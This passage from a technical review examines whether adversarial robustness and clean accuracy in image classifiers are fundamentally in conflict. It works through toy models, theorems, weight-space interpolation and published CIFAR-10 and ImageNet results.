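Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, gave the best-known argument for a fundamental tradeoff. Their example has the same kinds of features as Tramèr and Boneh's toy problem. The robust feature, x₁, equals the label y with probability p, here 95%. The d weak features each have a mean of ηy, and with η = 3/√d they add up to a useful score:

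$$z = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=2}^{d+1} x_i, \qquad \text{with mean } 3y \text{ and variance } 1$$

The sign of z gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. But an ℓ∞ attacker with radius 2η can reverse the weak features, which moves the mean of z from 3y to −3y. If d is large, the same attacker can hardly change x₁.

Now take the classifier sign(r·x₁ + z), where r sets how much it relies on the robust feature. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, its accuracies for large d are

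$$\text{clean} = 0.95\,\Phi(3+r) + 0.05\,\Phi(3-r), \qquad \text{robust} = 0.95\,\Phi(r-3) + 0.05\,\Phi(-r-3)$$

The last column of the table gives the highest robust accuracy that any classifier with the same clean accuracy could have.

| r | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Limit on robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
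| 4 | 95.8% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| 6 | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.9% |

The classifier with r = 3 is a soup because its weights on x₁ and z, (3, 1), are the equal average of (0, 1) and (6, 1). Every other value of r between 0 and 6 also gives a mixture of those two classifiers, and both accuracies change smoothly with r. They change slowly near the ends of this range and quickly in the middle, as most scores of the token soups did.

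The limit comes from a theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. If a classifier's clean error is δ, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta = 19\,\delta$$

An input with x₁ = +1 whose weak features point to −1 could be either an attacked example with the label +1, since x₁ is right in 95% of cases, or an unaltered example with the label −1, from the 5% of cases where x₁ is wrong. The two look the same, so a classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong, and each point of clean error gains at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy. This limit holds for every classifier, including deep networks, and for any amount of training data.

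At r = 3, the clean error is 2.5%, which allows a robust accuracy of at most 47.5%, and the soup reaches that limit. The tradeoff is still unavoidable, even though the path is smooth and the soup in the middle is as good as any classifier can be.

The limit here is a straight line that almost coincides with the chord. Choosing between r = 0 and r = 6 by a fair coin toss gives 97.4% clean and 47.5% robust accuracy, practically the same as the soup. Among real networks, the co-trained ViT-B16 was almost ten points above the chord between the separately trained networks, so those two were not the ends of a limit like this one. There could still be a tradeoff, because a true limit can also curve above the chord.

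*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, gives another example. The paper splits robust error into clean error and boundary error, the share of inputs that are classified correctly but lie within the attacker's reach of the decision boundary. In the example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label switches every ε, the attacker's radius. A classifier that labels every input correctly has no clean error but 100% robust error, because the attacker can push any input across a switch. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% clean error and 50% robust error.

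A smooth path connects these two classifiers as well. If a classifier follows the true labels on a share s of the line and answers "positive" on the rest, its clean error is (1−s)/2 and its robust error is about (1+s)/2. But in this example, the attacker's change to the input also changes the true label. For photographs, researchers choose a radius small enough that people notice no difference, so the example is a poor guide to whether image classifiers face an unavoidable tradeoff.

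### Whether the classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real image data allows both kinds of accuracy. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. If this distance is always at least 2r, a simple classifier resists every attack of radius r:

1. Measure the distance from the input to each class, meaning to the closest image that belongs to it.
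2. Return the class with the smallest distance.

An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. An attack of radius r changes each distance by at most r, so the distance to the correct class stays at most r and the distance to every other class stays at least r.

In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, while an attack radius of 0.031 requires a separation of only 0.062. In Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes, the smallest distance is 0.180 after excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images. Even a radius of 4/255 would require only 0.031. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff results from current training methods.

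The measurements are convincing, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because images in a finite sample can be far apart even when the underlying classes overlap. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features, the attacker's radius is 0.06, so the test requires a distance of 0.12. With so many independently noisy features, two random examples almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one of them. The data would pass the test, although no classifier can avoid the tradeoff.

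Yang and colleagues reply to Tsipras and colleagues that the theorem requires an attack at least as large as the distance between the class means, while real attacks are much smaller than the distances they measured. However, Yang and colleagues measured distances between individual images, whereas the theorem concerns how far the average value of a weak feature differs between classes.

Human vision is better evidence than a smooth path that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. People usually give a photograph the same label before and after a small attack. However, Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks also use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows only that robustness is possible at a lower clean accuracy than that of the best networks.

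Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, training may be unable to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) illustrates this with a theorem about a family of data distributions. For each distribution, a fully robust classifier exists and a learner can find a linear classifier that is perfectly accurate on clean data, but the learner may still be unable to learn a robust one from the data.

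### How much of the tradeoff comes from limited data

Yang and colleagues' training experiments suggest that limited data is a cause of the tradeoff. An adversarially trained network correctly labelled about 93% of attacked CIFAR-10 training images, but only 43.51% of attacked test images. Its clean accuracy also fell, from 99.84% on training images to 83.51% on test images. So the network can fit both clean and attacked training images, but it generalizes poorly to new ones. Adding dropout to TRADES raised its test accuracy under a ten-step attack from 48.58% to 52.32%. Clean accuracy rose only from 84.46% to 84.69%, still about nine points below that of a normally trained network.

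*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how extra training examples can make a model worse even when their labels are correct. It studies linear regression where a model with zero clean error and zero robust error exists. In this setting, when several models fit the training data, training picks the one with the smallest weights.

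Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1). The smallest model that fits it is (0, 0, 1), which has an error of 1 in the first weight. Now add the correctly labelled example (1, 1, 0). The smallest model that fits both is (½, ½, 1), which has errors of ½ in the first weight and ½ in the second. If the second feature varies more than the first, with a variance of 9 instead of 1, the expected squared error rises from 1 to

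$$1\cdot\tfrac14 + 9\cdot\tfrac14 = 2.5$$

The extra example is correct, but it makes the model worse on typical inputs. A third example, such as (1, −1, 0), would determine all the weights and remove the error, so the problem disappears with enough data.

To reduce the harm, Raghunathan and colleagues used robust self-training (RST). A normally trained network labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second network then trains on these and the original labelled images, including attacked versions. They proved that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, RST never has a higher clean error than normal training, and its robust error equals its clean error. The table shows RST's results with a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, using a 20-step attack at 8/255.

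| Training | Extra unlabelled images | Clean | Attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| RST with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| RST with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With the extra images, adversarial training gained 4.5 points of clean accuracy and 12.7 points of accuracy under attack. Its clean accuracy was still 4.6 points below that of standard self-training with the same images. Without them the gap was 7.9 points, so the extra data closed about two fifths of it. More data might close the rest, but this experiment can't show that it would.

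The two groups also disagree about the effect of more labelled data. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when there are few training images, especially on MNIST, and lowers it when there are many. Both could be right, since Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min and colleagues in which, for small perturbations, the gap first widens and then closes as data grows.

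### Newer explanations

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) connects the tradeoff to network size. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features overlap. An attacker can then change many overlapping features slightly, and the small errors add up. In a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers, adversarial training reduced the overlap. The evidence from real networks is less direct. Sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activity into separate features, reconstructed the activity of a ResNet-18 better when the network was more robust.

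If robustness requires features to overlap less, a network of a given size has room for fewer of them, which could lower its clean accuracy. The tradeoff would then be unavoidable for that network but not for a larger one. The much smaller ResNet-50 lost more clean accuracy than the ViT-B16 at the same radius, but the two differ in more than size, so size may not explain the difference.

Other recent work suggests that standard adversarial training gives up some clean accuracy without gaining robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the images on which an attack with a tenth of the usual radius could fool the network. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly affected the network's final robustness, and it improved clean accuracy when the attack strength was chosen well. Weakening the attack on the other images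 greatly reduced robustness. A network trained in the standard way is therefore not on the frontier, and at least part of the usual tradeoff comes from the training method.

*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images fool networks trained with every method compared. The researchers attribute this to requiring a network to put an attacked image in the same class as the original. Their method adds a dummy class for each real class, lets the network assign attacked images to it, and then converts dummy-class predictions back to the real class. They report gains in both clean and robust accuracy. But we would also expect some images to fool every method if the tradeoff were fundamental. The conversion also happens outside the part of the network that gradients pass through, so a fair test of robustness needs an attack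 that takes it into account.

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, examine more directly whether the tradeoff has a structure in weight space. When they adversarially fine-tuned a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, 5% of the weights received 67.7% of the total gradient. Updating only 3.6% of the weights gave higher robust accuracy than updating all of them, under each of four attacks. This supports the geometric view to the extent that changing which weights were updated produced a better network. However, the selected weights also affect clean accuracy. Setting the top 5% to zero lowered clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82% and accuracy under attack from 43.60% to 3.70%.

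Each improvement of this kind shows that an earlier method fell short of the frontier, but not how far the frontier itself can move.

### Natural shifts and negative weights

The conflict between adversarial robustness and robustness to natural shifts can also be unavoidable when a smooth path connects the two models. In the linear model of Moayeri and colleagues, adversarial training can favour spurious features even with unlimited data. Both the ordinary and the adversarial loss are convex functions of the weights in this model, so neither has a barrier on the straight line between their minima.

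For photographs, they tried to distinguish the harm done by spurious features from the general loss of clean accuracy. Across their ResNets, ImageNet-C accuracy was a roughly constant share of ImageNet accuracy, so adversarial training did no harm there beyond the loss of clean accuracy. On ObjectNet, where backgrounds and viewpoints change, the share fell. For the ViT-B16, the share fell on ImageNet-C too, from 78% for the nominal network to 72% for the adversarially trained one.

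The example with x₁ and z also lets us compare a natural shift with an attack. Suppose a shift reverses z, perhaps because each picture has the texture of a wrong class, but leaves x₁ unchanged. The shifted inputs look just like the attacked ones, so the limit of 19δ still applies, and no single classifier can do very well on both ordinary and shifted images.

But a shift, unlike an attack, doesn't change with the classifier, so someone who knows about the shift can give z a negative weight. The classifier sign(−z) is right 99.9% of the time on shifted images but only 0.1% of the time on ordinary ones, even without an attack. Adjusting the classifier to a known shift avoids the limit only because the user can choose a different classifier for each kind of image.

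Extrapolation can produce such a negative weight. Take the nominal classifier sign(z) and a partly robust one with r = 4, and scale each pair of weights to length 1. Mixing them in proportions of −0.4 and 1.4 gives

$$1.4\,(0.970,\;0.243) - 0.4\,(0,\;1) = (1.358,\;-0.060)$$

Accuracy on shifted images rises from 79.9% for the partly robust classifier to 95.0%, while accuracy on ordinary images falls from 95.8% to 95.0%.

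Similarly, the nominal weight of −0.4 in the soups that Croce and colleagues found for Conflict Stimuli may cancel the robust networks' remaining reliance on texture. In the example, nearly all of the gain comes from cancelling the weight on z, and very little from using z in reverse. Testing the soup on ordinary photographs would help distinguish cancellation from reversal, because a network that used texture in reverse should do badly on them. Deep networks aren't linear, so the comparison is only suggestive.

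### When the straight line is the frontier

Whether a soup gives the best possible compromise depends on how the two losses curve. *Rewarded soups* (2023), which averages networks fine-tuned for different rewards, contains a calculation that also applies here. Suppose that near the two networks the clean and adversarial losses, apart from constants, are

$$L_N(\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_N)^{\top}H_N(\theta-\theta_N), \qquad L_A(\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_A)^{\top}H_A(\theta-\theta_A)$$

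If both Hessians are positive definite, every point on the frontier minimises (1−μ)L_N + μL_A for some μ between 0 and 1. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

$$(1-\mu)H_N(\theta-\theta_N) + \mu H_A(\theta-\theta_A) = 0$$

With equal Hessians, H cancels and leaves

$$\theta = (1-\mu)\,\theta_N + \mu\,\theta_A$$

The frontier is then the straight line between the two networks, and the soups cover all of it. No other network in the region improves on a soup in one loss without being worse in the other. Interpolation can therefore be smooth even when no network in that region of weight space avoids the tradeoff. A network in another region, or with another architecture, might still do better.

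If the Hessians differ, the solution is

$$\theta = \big[(1-\mu)H_N+\mu H_A\big]^{-1}\big[(1-\mu)H_N\theta_N+\mu H_A\theta_A\big]$$

This is usually a curve that meets the straight line only at the two ends. For example, take a network with two weights, u and v, and the losses

$$L_N = 10u^2 + v^2, \qquad L_A = (u-1)^2 + 10(v-1)^2$$

The nominal network is at (0, 0) and the adversarially trained one at (1, 1), and each has a loss of 11 on the other's task. Their equal average, (0.5, 0.5), has a loss of 2.75 on both tasks, compared with 5.5 on the chord. But the point (1/11, 10/11) has a loss of only 0.91 on both. Its loss is low because u, which matters most for the clean loss, is close to the nominal network's value, while v is close to the adversarially trained network's value. So a soup can have half the loss on the chord and still have three times the loss of the best compromise.

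*Rewarded soups* also limits how much the line can miss, assuming that the two Hessians have the same principal directions. Let M be the largest ratio between their curvatures in any direction, and let Δ be the loss that each network adds on the other's task. For an equal weighting of the two losses, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{\Delta}{4}\left(\frac{M-1}{M+1}\right)^2$$

This bound is about 3% of Δ for M = 2 and 17% for M = 10. The example above reaches the bound, with a shortfall of 1.84 and Δ = 11.

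The Hessians of real networks probably differ, since raising clean accuracy with RiFT reduced robustness in some layers but not in others. *Rewarded soups* attributes the shortfall to using one proportion for every weight, and suggests setting the proportions from estimates of the curvature. In its image-captioning experiments, interpolating through a network trained on both rewards gave better compromises than interpolating directly between the two networks trained on one reward each. The soups of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 networks also did worse than joint training. The best point on a line is therefore only a lower bound on what the architecture can achieve.

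### What would count against a fundamental tradeoff

The clearest evidence that the tradeoff is not fundamental would be one fixed network that matches or beats the best normally trained network on clean images and the best robust network under attack, with the same data, architecture and compute. To count against the wider tradeoff, it would also have to beat both networks on naturally shifted images. A family of soups can't provide this evidence if its best clean and best robust scores come from different mixtures.

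On some tasks, adversarial training improves robustness without lowering clean accuracy. On MNIST, an adversarially trained network in Yang and colleagues' experiments had 99.31% clean accuracy and 97.21% under attack, compared with 99.20% and 59.83% for a normally trained one. Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar result on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could rotate and shift images. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised accuracy under this attack from 0.2% to 73.9% and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. With robust self-training (RST), the figures were 75.1% and 95.8%. Whether robustness lowers clean accuracy therefore depends on the data and the threat model.

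WiSE-FT is the corresponding case for natural distribution shifts. Its equal average of the weights of CLIP and a fine-tuned copy beat both models on ImageNet and on the shifted datasets. The apparent tradeoff between those two goals therefore came from where the two models lay in weight space. The evidence for this is the accuracy of that single mixture, not the smoothness of the path between the models.

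Nothing comparable exists for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Generalist beat ordinary adversarial training on both measures but was about two points below the nominal WideResNet on clean images. The co-trained ViT-B16 beat the nominal network on all eight ImageNet test sets, but only in a mode with almost no robustness. ΔCLIP came close to the original CLIP's average clean accuracy, but the two models differ in size and training data.

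Evidence for a fundamental tradeoff is harder to get, because failing to find a better network doesn't prove that none exists. Researchers could train increasingly large nominal and robust networks on increasing amounts of data. If the gap in clean accuracy stopped shrinking while still well above zero, limited data and network size would become less likely explanations. They could also ask people to label the attacked images that fool every network. If people label them as accurately as the best nominal network labels the originals, the attacked images still contain enough information to be classified correctly.
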